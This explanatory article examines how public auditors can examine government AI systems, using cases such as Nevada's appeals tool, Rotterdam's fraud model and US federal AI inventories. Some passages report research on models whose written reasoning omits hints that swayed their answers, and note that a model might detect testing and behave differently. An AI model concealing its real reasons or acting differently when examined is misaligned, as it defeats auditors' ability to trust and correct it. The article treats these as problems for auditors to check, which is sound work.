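# Auditing government AI systems as they become more capable

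## What it means to audit a government AI system

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to score benefit claims, pick tax returns for inspection, answer questions from the public, draft rules and support military targeting. In an audit of such a system, someone who did not build or run it examines it against stated criteria and reports the findings. The practice comes from public finance. Most countries have a supreme audit institution, an independent national auditor of public bodies. In the United States it is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), founded in 1921. INTOSAI, the international organisation of these auditors, describes their work in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) as objectively obtaining and evaluating evidence to determine whether actual conditions meet established criteria.

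That description doesn't depend on paper ledgers, and most of it applies to software, but evidence is a problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework for auditors and the agencies they examine, gives two reasons an AI system can be opaque. Its workings may be inherently hard to understand, or the vendor may keep them secret. A better contract can end the secrecy but won't help auditors understand a model that its own makers cannot fully explain.

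### One refused claim

The example agency is an invented benefits agency that decides one million claims a year with an AI system that recommends approval or refusal. Its figures are used only for arithmetic.

When a caseworker signs a refusal that an AI system recommended, the agency can reverse it on reconsideration, and an appeal body or a court can reverse it later. Each reviews only that claimant's file. The agency also owes the claimant an explanation, from either the official who signed the refusal or the head responsible for the service. Accountability is this duty of an identifiable official or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. The agency keeps that duty even if it bought the software from a vendor.

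Auditing the system is separate from deciding a claimant's appeal. An auditor might draw a few thousand files, perhaps including this claimant's, and check how often the system wrongly recommends refusal, and for whom. INTOSAI identifies three parties to an audit: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users of the report, such as a legislature or the general public. The claimant is included only as a member of the public. Most auditors cannot restore a payment, although in some countries the audit institution is a court with authority over officials who handle public money. An audit can find patterns of error in refusals that look reasonable individually, which an appeal generally cannot do.

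Oversight is the broadest of the terms, covering all supervision of a system, including the caseworker's signature, the monitoring of refusal rates, the power to switch the system off, and audit itself. Agencies tend to rely on the signature. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it a myth that a human "in the loop" preserves accountability, because that person often comes in after other people have fixed the objectives, data and trade-offs. His main example is a hypothetical city platform, which shows how review could become empty but not how often it does. He also thinks audits come too late in the decision cycle. This is fair criticism of an audit that only samples outputs, but under GAO's framework auditors also examine a system's goals, its data and the division of responsibility around it, and they can do all of this before launch.

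Having a person sign off on an AI system's work also costs money. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing and resource cuts. Rojas would let AI run without a person only with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping people in the loop. If agencies review fewer cases individually, they will have to rely more on audits.

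Nevada has built a system similar to the example agency's, but for a later stage of the process. The state began working with Google in September 2023 to clear a backlog of unemployment appeals. *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that the state holds hearings by video and transcribes them. The AI compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which a human referee verifies. *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (Gizmodo) reported that officials expected the time for writing a determination to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The head of the department told The Nevada Independent that it had fixed these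 faults. The state's own account, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, presents the tool as a way to apply the law more consistently. It may well do so, but it could also repeat the same mistake across many cases. Because the AI advises the body that hears claimants' appeals, an auditor would want to know how often referees depart from its recommendations.

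Whether an auditor could find that out depends on auditability, the degree to which a system, its records and its surroundings allow an examiner to reach a justified conclusion. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe it as the capacity of a system, and of the processes around its development, testing, deployment and maintenance, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which makes its workings understandable to people. By their account, a system that lacks both can still be auditable if an outsider can access its documentation, data trail and logs. A system can also be transparent without being auditable. If the example agency published its model's code but kept no record of which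 version handled which claim, an auditor could not establish what happened to the claimant.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarly between accountability as the goal, auditability as a property of the system, and auditing as the process. Its central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from its definition of accountability as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Accountability in the ordinary political sense doesn't require auditability, since a minister can lose office over a system that nobody managed to examine. But the minister still cannot give a true account of what the system did, which is the part of accountability that the claimant needs.

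### Five requirements

An audit needs criteria, evidence, access, a competent and independent examiner, and someone obliged to act on the findings. If any one of these is missing, the audit fails.

Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, which, Carson Now reported, meant that state workers judged the decision correct nine times out of ten. An auditor can use this criterion because it specifies a number and who judges. But at the example agency, a system could meet it while making 100,000 wrong recommendations a year, even if nearly all of them were refusals or affected one group of claimants. With no criterion at all, the auditor could report a 10 percent error rate but could not say whether the system had failed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that the policy, scope, records and decision rule must all be fixed before the check. Otherwise, an agency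 could look at the error rate and then choose a threshold that the system meets.

In 2019, Buenos Aires linked its street cameras to a face-recognition system for finding fugitives. Verma and colleagues recount how litigation revealed that police had improperly queried nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and that at least 140 wrongful stops or arrests followed. Because the system lacked logging and accuracy records, an auditor would have had little evidence for calculating its error rate.

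Even a long log can be useless to an auditor. Nian and colleagues note that checking a rule against a log can give three results: complied, violated, or undecidable. If a field needed to decide the rule is missing from every relevant entry, the result is undecidable, however many entries there are. Suppose the example agency's rule is that a caseworker must approve every refusal before the letter goes out, and the log holds the recommendation, the letter and the caseworker's name but not the time of approval. An auditor then cannot tell whether the caseworker reviewed the refusal before the letter went out or just added a signature the next morning. Under INTOSAI's standard, auditors who cannot get enough evidence disclaim an opinion if the gap is both material and pervasive. A disclaimer is neither a pass nor a fail.

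Examiners sometimes cannot get evidence that exists. Since January 2026, the WISeR pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has required patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, and the government invited them to use AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue for documents about the programme. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) describes the roughly 1,000 pages that the group released that September. National auditors should be better placed to get such evidence. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) lists unrestricted access to information among its principles and calls for powers to obtain it in a "timely, unfettered" and direct way. The declaration is not law, however,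 and an auditor's actual powers depend on national law and, increasingly, on what information the agency's contract requires a vendor to provide.

Auditors with partial access to a system can answer only some questions about it. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, but in 2016 journalists compared its scores with what defendants later did. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor disputed that the tool was biased. Verma and colleagues describe COMPAS as not auditable, which seems a little too strong, because outsiders could measure a disparity even though they could not trace its cause.

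An auditor must be independent and have the skills the audit requires. In WISeR, contractors' pay depends on requests that did not end in a paid claim, according to a GAO finding reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). A human clinician must review each denial before it goes out, and the contractor loses its fee for a case if the patient appeals successfully. Still, a contractor that audited its own denials would have a financial interest in the result. An impartial auditor with no knowledge of statistics might find five wrong recommendations in 50 files and report a 10 percent error rate. By the usual 95 percent confidence calculation, that sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent, or roughly 30,000 to 220,000 claims a year at the example agency. INTOSAI lets auditors bring in outside experts, but the audit institution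 keeps sole responsibility for its opinion.

Finally, somebody has to act on an audit's findings. The journalists who examined COMPAS could publish theirs but could not require an answer, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the tool's use to continue, warning that a score should not be the sole basis for a decision. Even national auditors have limited power. They follow up on their findings, and when an agency does too little, the remedy in INTOSAI's standard is another report.

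A case in the Netherlands met all five requirements. The agency that pays student grants, DUO, used an algorithm to choose which students to check. When people raised concerns about its fairness, DUO gave external auditors the data and documents they needed, and the auditors found indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the education minister apologised, and the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. Verma and colleagues consider this an example of auditability done right. The audit did go well, but it started only after DUO had used the algorithm from 2012 to 2023.

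### Four kinds of system

DUO's algorithm was a set of coded rules, the least capable kind of government AI, in which people write every step the software carries out. Its three factors were type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Some legal definitions of AI exclude such rules, although they can select a student for a home inspection just as effectively as more capable systems can. Anyone reading the full rules would have found no mention of origin. The discrimination showed up only when auditors compared the rules' effects across groups of students.

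A statistical risk score comes from a model that learns from past cases which features go together with an outcome, then rates new cases. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses machine-learning models to find anomalies in tax returns. It groups the flagged returns and compares them with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud, an IRS official said in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026). Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses risk scores in child-welfare screening.

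General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, can do many tasks that nobody specifically built them to do. The US State Department gives its staff an assistant of this kind, StateChat, which saves people about two hours a week on average, according to one official. Nevada's appeals tool has a narrower job: it reads transcripts and drafts rulings. Employees decide what to use an open-ended assistant like StateChat for, so an auditor may have no fixed list of uses to start from.

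An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases, email or code. The US Transportation Security Administration uses one to handle 100,000 conversations with travellers a month. Its vendor, Salesforce, says 96 percent are resolved without escalation to a human, according to Robles (2026), in *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*. That figure is weak evidence of how often the answers were right. The IRS is piloting an agent for more consequential work. Once a return is under suspicion, the agent would read and summarise the taxpayer's reply, build a case and hand the file to an employee for the decision. The official in charge told Bracken that a human will always make the judgments. But the employee would judge from a file the agent had assembled, and it is hard to notice from a summary alone that the agent overlooked documents,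 as Nevada's tool did in testing.

The IRS example also shows that one case can pass through several kinds of system. A risk score triggers the case, an AI agent prepares it, and a person closes it. An auditor who examines only one of these stages could find nothing wrong even though the taxpayer's complaint goes unanswered. With each successive kind of system, auditors also have less to read and must rely more on observing what the system does.

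### What is different about the state

A customer turned down by one bank's model can apply to another bank, but the example agency's claimant has no other agency to try. Bad service therefore does not drive users away, and the agency gets no market signal that its system is failing. The state also has coercive powers, such as demanding a tax return, opening an investigation or making an arrest. One person in the Buenos Aires case spent six days in jail because of a clerical error. In the Netherlands, officials using a childcare-benefits algorithm falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, and the affair led the government to resign in 2021.

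Public agencies must also generally give reasons when they decide against someone. Private firms must give reasons in some fields, such as credit, but not in many others. A caseworker who can only report that the model gave a high score has not given a reason in this sense, because the claimant cannot contest it. The law may also impose duties on the state before a system starts. Kenya's High Court halted a national digital-identity scheme in 2021 because the government had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law required.

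These duties make government systems easier to audit in one respect. The WISeR records were released because a public agency held them and a public-records law applied. A private insurer running the same software would not have faced such a request. Secrecy makes audits harder. Tax authorities withhold their selection rules so that fraudsters cannot adapt to them, and armed forces and intelligence services classify whole systems. An examiner with the right clearance can still audit a classified system, but the intended users of the report may be a few legislators meeting in private.

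## How growing capability changes what can be examined

Anyone who wanted to know how DUO picked students for inspection could read the rules and apply them by hand. Few systems that agencies now adopt allow this. As systems become more capable, auditors lose some of their methods and have to rely on others.

| System | What an auditor can do | What the auditor has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | Read the rule and apply it by hand | Nothing yet |
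| Statistical risk score | Recompute the score, changing one input at a time | Readable logic |
| General-purpose model | Sample its answers, often several times per case | A fixed task and repeatable output |
| Agent | Reconstruct the chain of actions | A single point of decision |

### From reading to reconstructing

Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model in 2017 to look for welfare fraud. Until 2021 the city ranked its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients by risk score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model has 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people using up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns each person a number. Anyone can follow one tree, but each tree corrects the mistakes of the trees before it and the score combines all 500, so no single tree explains a person's score.

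Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and recomputed the scores. Its journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, left all other inputs alone and compared the results. Equal treatment in this sense requires

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c),

where d = 1 means a high-risk label, G is the group and C is everything else the model knows about the person. Being a woman raised the score, and so did being young or a parent. The journalists could not check whether the people with higher scores had in fact committed more fraud, because the city withheld those outcomes. Still, they learned more from running the model than they could have from reading it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make the general point that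 one cannot tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code.

Rotterdam's model gives the same score every time it receives the same inputs, but a general-purpose model may not. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and that the software often draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Fixing the starting point of the random-number generator makes the draw repeatable, but the output can still change. The provider's servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the probabilities, and the documents the model retrieves may have changed since the original decision.

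Some of this variation is avoidable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how engineers at Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batching and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model. Throughput fell by about 60 percent, though another team later reduced the loss to about 34 percent. An agency could therefore get repeatable outputs if it accepted a slower or more expensive service.

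Without it, an auditor has to treat each answer as one draw from many possible answers. Suppose the auditor reruns the refused claim at the example agency 50 times and the system recommends refusal in 15 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying chance of refusal is then about 18 to 45 percent. The auditor can report as a finding that chance played a large part in the result, but cannot say that the system "would" refuse this claim.

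More capable systems also lack a fixed task. Rotterdam's model only scored people for fraud, so one definition of error covered all its work. With an open-ended assistant like StateChat, an auditor would have to decide which uses to sample and what counts as an error in each. A single error rate would count clumsy meeting notes and wrong legal advice together.

Agents add a sequence of actions to what an auditor must examine. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, has nearly 200 agents running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*), and the Energy Department is deploying them across its national laboratories (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). At each step, the model produces text, the surrounding software turns that text into an action such as a database query,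 and the result becomes part of what the model reads next. A small difference early on can lead the agent to a different file and then a different conclusion. If each step of a 29-step task had a 98 percent chance of going the same way on a rerun, independently of the others, the whole sequence would repeat only 56 percent of the time. An auditor therefore has to work mainly from the record of what the agent did.

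*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automated methods can find the step and component responsible for a failure. The researchers collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable and the component responsible. This step need not contain the first mistake. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the experts blamed that component. The experts did not always agree at first, particularly about the step. Given the complete record and the correct answer to the task, the best method that did not rerun anything identified the right component 65.9 percent of the time and the right step 30.3 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the system's configuration details, it found the right step only 17 percent of the time. Rerunning the system from suspect points raised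 the step figure with full records to 33.3 percent.

Newer models do better at naming the component. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on logs averaging 29 steps. The best model named the right component 82 percent of the time, but none found the right step more than 40 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the logs, which record what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues had judged that in at least 21 percent of the cases in the same collection, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. The tasks were limited to web research and coding, and a human auditor with a week for one file might do better. For now, an agency that plans to use software to explain its agents' failures should expect the software to pick the wrong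 step more often than the right one.

### Four causes

Opacity comes partly from capability, since the largest models are both the most capable and the hardest to understand. But less capable systems can be opaque too. By the city's own evaluation, Rotterdam's model was only 50 percent more accurate at finding fraud than random selection. Some opacity comes from poor documentation. Verma and colleagues separate technical opacity from organisational failings, and note that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. Good documentation would not make 500 decision trees readable, but an auditor could learn from it why Rotterdam fed caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance into a fraud model.

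More capable models can do a wider range of tasks. A model that can summarise a medical report can usually also draft a refusal letter, even if nobody planned for that use. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year, while their AI uses of all kinds nearly doubled. An agency can still limit a tool to some of the tasks its model can do, as Nevada did by giving its appeals tool one job.

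Speed and volume depend mostly on how an agency deploys its AI. The example agency had a million claims a year before it had any AI. If a person spent ten minutes checking each recommendation, the work would take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly 100 full-time staff, and cutting those posts would be a staffing decision. The US agriculture official whom Will quoted also blamed cuts. Volume is less of a problem for auditors than for caseworkers. With a random sample of 2,000 files, auditors can measure a 10 percent error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points, whether the agency decides one million claims or ten million. Speed is more dangerous, because many errors can occur before anyone checks. A fault unnoticed for 30 days at the example agency could affect about 82,000 claims.

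How a government buys AI affects whether an outside vendor can update it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may silently put a new version of a model behind the same name, which changes the outputs even if the agency changes nothing. An auditor who starts work six months after a claim was refused may therefore test a different system from the one that handled it. An agency that runs its own copy of a model can keep the version fixed, but it misses improvements until it installs them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists the choice between agency-directed and vendor-driven approaches among the trade-offs agencies face when they acquire AI.

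So an agency has more control than the term "black box" implies. It could host a fixed version of a large model, give it a single task and pay people to read a share of the cases. The model would be just as opaque, but the other three causes would be much weaker.

### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government cannot stay simple enough to avoid these difficulties, because new technology creates problems that only a more expert government can solve. That expertise then makes government harder for courts, legislators and the public to oversee, which he calls the capability-accountability trap. He starts in 1887, when the US Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. Judges could not work out whether a freight rate was reasonable, so they came to ask whether the commission had followed fair procedures and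 had enough evidence. Such procedures accumulate until they are themselves hard to follow. Caputo's example is a recent revision of an American air-quality standard, which took three years to change one number and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

Caputo places scrutability between capability and accountability. He defines it as how easily people who must oversee or contest official action can understand that action. Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision. Responsibility scrutability is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible for it. An agency can have one without the other. For example, when a caseworker signs a refusal that a large model recommended, the claimant knows whose decision it was, but perhaps nobody knows why the model recommended it.

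With AI agents, even when the methods that Chen and colleagues tested succeed, they identify only a software component, such as a planner or a verifier. A legislature cannot hold software accountable, so someone still has to connect that component to the official who approved it.

Caputo thinks AI could also be the solution, because overseers can use it to read complicated records and because one audit of a system can cover every case the system handles. But he concedes that the legal reforms he proposes will fail if audit costs rise as fast as model complexity.

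The evidence so far is mixed. Changing one trait and recomputing the score takes an auditor about as much work for a model with 5,000 trees as for one with 500. But the work grows with the number of tasks for a general-purpose model, and with the number of steps for an agent. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best score for finding the right step was 52 percent on logs averaging nine steps and 39 percent on the 29-step logs, although the two sets differ in more than length. Caputo's condition therefore looks most plausible for narrow, high-volume work such as benefit claims, where he also considers the problem most tractable.

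### Are officials any easier to audit?

In many offices the alternative to AI is a person using judgment, not the readable rulebook considered so far. Writing about discrimination law, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that AI can be easier to examine than a person. A caseworker accused of bias may lie, or may not know her own reasons, since psychologists have found that people often construct them after the fact. An auditor cannot ask her to decide the same claim again with only the claimant's sex changed and no memory of the first attempt, but can run that test on a model with 5,000 old claims. The auditor can also ask what data the developers used and what outcome they trained the model to predict, and can see exactly where officials overrode it.

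*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls human minds "true black boxes" and argues that a correction to a shared model reaches every later case. If one of several thousand caseworkers is biased, reversing a single decision on appeal does little for the rest of the system and may not even change how that person decides the next claim. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a legal analysis, judges that examining human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and bias tests is almost certainly more expensive than examining a model, though it accepts that more opaque models take more resources to examine. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that, in principle, an auditor could examine AI systems far more easily than people, because AI systems write out their reasoning and leave records as they work, which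 other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour.

Much of this, but not all, still applies to large models. Kleinberg and colleagues were describing a model trained to make one prediction, with a stated objective and a known set of data. An agency that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot show an auditor the model's objective or training data, only the written instructions it gave the model. The auditor can still change one detail of a claim and rerun it, provided that each run is repeated enough times and the model does not detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An agency may also be unable to correct the bias it finds. Rotterdam found bias in its own model, could not eliminate it and suspended the system.

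Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always mention what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a suggestion of which answer the user preferred. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests of two models found rates of 25 and 39 percent. These rates are rough, since different ways of classifying the same cases gave results almost 13 percentage points apart. In a benefits office, the equivalent of a hint might be an old note in the file saying that a colleague suspected fraud, and even the best of these models would sometimes follow the note without mentioning it.

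Using a simple keyword count, Young also found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases, but in their answers in only 28.6 percent. An agency that keeps the answer and discards the reasoning would lose most of these acknowledgments.

A model can also write out reasoning that it did not use to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, and other work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. If so, explanations may be least reliable for routine claims, which require the least reasoning.

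Officials also rationalise, so none of this makes AI worse than they are, but an auditor should treat written reasoning as a claim to be checked. One check is to remove the suspicious note and rerun the file. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses another, inserting an error into the reasoning to see whether it affects what follows. If the model reaches the same answer anyway, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. Caputo, who lists invented rationales among the ways his scheme could fail, would also check every piece of evidence an explanation cites against the record.

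All of these checks need material that somebody has kept. Kleinberg and colleagues make their whole argument conditional on a duty to store an algorithm's components, including its training data, and warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention by the AI company, and in those cases the only record is what the agency logs. Someone also has to examine the system, however well documented it is. Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

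## Finding the systems: inventories, registers and impact assessments

Auditors cannot audit a system they do not know exists. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a US agency, used an AI translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before its public list of AI uses showed the tool as deployed, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The earlier list included the tool as not yet deployed. An auditor working from that list would have had no reason to ask for interview transcripts.

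Governments try to close this gap with registers and impact assessments. A register, or inventory, lists the AI systems or uses that public bodies declare. In an impact assessment, an agency sets out, preferably before launch, how a system could affect people. Agencies describe and classify their own systems in both, so auditors have to check this information as they would any other claim.

### What US agencies must declare

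*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21, requires most US federal agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. The requirement does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, or most basic and applied research. The memo's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, however serious the consequences. A US inventory would therefore have to include Rotterdam's fraud model but not DUO's algorithm for selecting students.

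Agencies can remove an entry from the public version of an AI inventory if the law protects the information. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) bars them from doing so to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or a violation of law.

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* described this as more than double the 1,757 of the year before, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the growth at nearly 70 percent. The figures differ because FedScoop's matches a later version of the 2024 file, which has 2,133 entries. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting of research projects, with no major change in actual use. Only 1,818 of the 3,611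 uses were deployed or in a pilot, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI the government runs.

According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), most entries also describe the system in a single sentence, without the context needed to understand its purpose.

The most important question an agency answers about an AI use is whether it is high-impact. Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if it meets two conditions. What the AI produces must be "a principal basis" for deciding or doing something, and the consequences for such things as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety must be significant, material, binding or legal. The memo lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including eligibility for benefits and the identification of criminal suspects. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does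 not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must report the determination to OMB, which can ask for the full explanation. Where the law allows, the agency must also publish a summary with the justification. Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026), or about 12 percent of the total.

The example agency's system would fall under the presumption for benefits. If the agency kept the high-impact label, it would have to test the system before launch, complete an impact assessment, monitor for harm, train the caseworkers, arrange suitable human oversight, offer claimants human review and an appeal, and collect feedback. The impact assessment would be the most useful of these to an auditor. It must cover the system's purpose, data and potential effects, and include comments from an agency reviewer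 who did not help develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must sign it, which shows who is responsible.

However, M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish these assessments. In the public inventory, they only state whether an assessment exists and describe the potential impacts in a text box. Outsiders have to obtain the assessment itself to judge its quality.

### The April 2026 deadline

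Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply these practices to high-impact uses or stop using the AI. A 2024 memo had imposed similar duties on "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* records that 206 of the 227 uses in those categories received extensions of up to a year. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can instead waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

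Agencies barely used the waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which reporters contacted 28 agencies, describes one waiver in use. The Energy Department used it for a document-search tool that it did not classify as high-impact. The reporters found that agencies relabeled systems far more often. Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.

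The Department of Homeland Security updated its list only in July. FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE had reported a licence-plate reader as operational since September 2025, but moved it back to "pilot" and also deleted the answers about safeguards.

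Some of these changes may well have been correct. A Copilot licence that staff use to tidy up emails, for example, is not a principal basis for decisions. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, which was the purpose of the deadline, and Homeland Security moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact. But downgrading a use takes an agency less work than complying, so an auditor with limited time should look first at uses whose label or stage changed close to the deadline.

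### How the label decides the scrutiny

Hiring is on the list of presumed high-impact categories. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, thought agencies were reading the standard too cautiously. It complained in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that filling a post took 87 days on average. Its August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, explains how agencies can conclude that common hiring tools are not high-impact, including tools that screen résumés, recommend which applicants fail the minimum qualifications, and score and rank candidates.

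OPM's argument depends on where the justification for a decision comes from. Suppose an AI tool summarises an application, and an official then reads the whole file, checks it against the requirements and records a conclusion that the source documents support. In OPM's view, the official's own judgment justifies that decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. OPM describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal", so an official's signature is not enough. If officials in practice approve the AI's outputs without looking at the underlying record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

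In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the clear instructions a positive step but objected that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the required safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which she told FedScoop is a much easier line to draw. Her test is easier to apply, but it would also cover spell-checkers and search tools, and agencies already struggled to comply when the category held only a few hundred uses.

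OPM's test is a reasonable definition, but agencies apply it before launch. If an agency decides then that its officials will review cases independently, it no longer has to do much of the testing and monitoring that could show whether they do. OPM partly guards against this by asking for accuracy checks on samples. Its model form also commits agencies to revisit the label if an audit shows that the review is not working, but this depends on someone doing the audit.

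Auditors could use simple data to test whether caseworkers independently review the AI's recommendations. Suppose auditors at the example agency find that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, or 100,000 a year, and that caseworkers depart from the recommendation in 5,000 cases. Even if every departure corrected an error, the caseworkers would have caught only one error in 20. That would be strong evidence that the AI's output, rather than independent review, was deciding claims, and that the use belonged in the high-impact category. The auditors could not make this comparison if the agency had stored only its final decisions.

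For scoring tools, OPM also wants each score to be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. An official can confirm this for coded rules by recalculating the score. If a large model produced the score, the official can check the passages its rationale cites, but Young's experiments suggest that the rationale may omit factors that influenced the score.

### Entries that change between years

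In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) followed individual AI uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. The entries have no lasting identifiers, so the researchers had to match those with the same identifier or title first, then score the remaining pairs for similarity and review the most likely matches by hand. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, and compared answers only where both years' rules required them.

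Of 272 linked uses that agencies had classified as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 44 were not classified as high-impact in 2025. The category names had changed more than the definitions, which in both years depended on whether the output was a principal basis for a decision. Sixteen of the 44 moved to a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not", which requires a written justification. The other 28 moved to "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and 18 of them gave no explanation. Across the whole 2025 inventory, the Justice Department justified all 32 of its entries in the new category with the same sentence, which restated the definition. Two of the department's bureaus listed PATTERN, which scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but only one classified it as high-impact.

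Some answers also disappeared between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the VA described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status as inputs. In 2025 it left those questions blank, with no sign that the system had changed. On four questions that the researchers tracked closely, the Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the new answers, and the VA accounted for 84 percent of the lost ones. Differences between the two years therefore mostly reflect how these two departments filled in the form.

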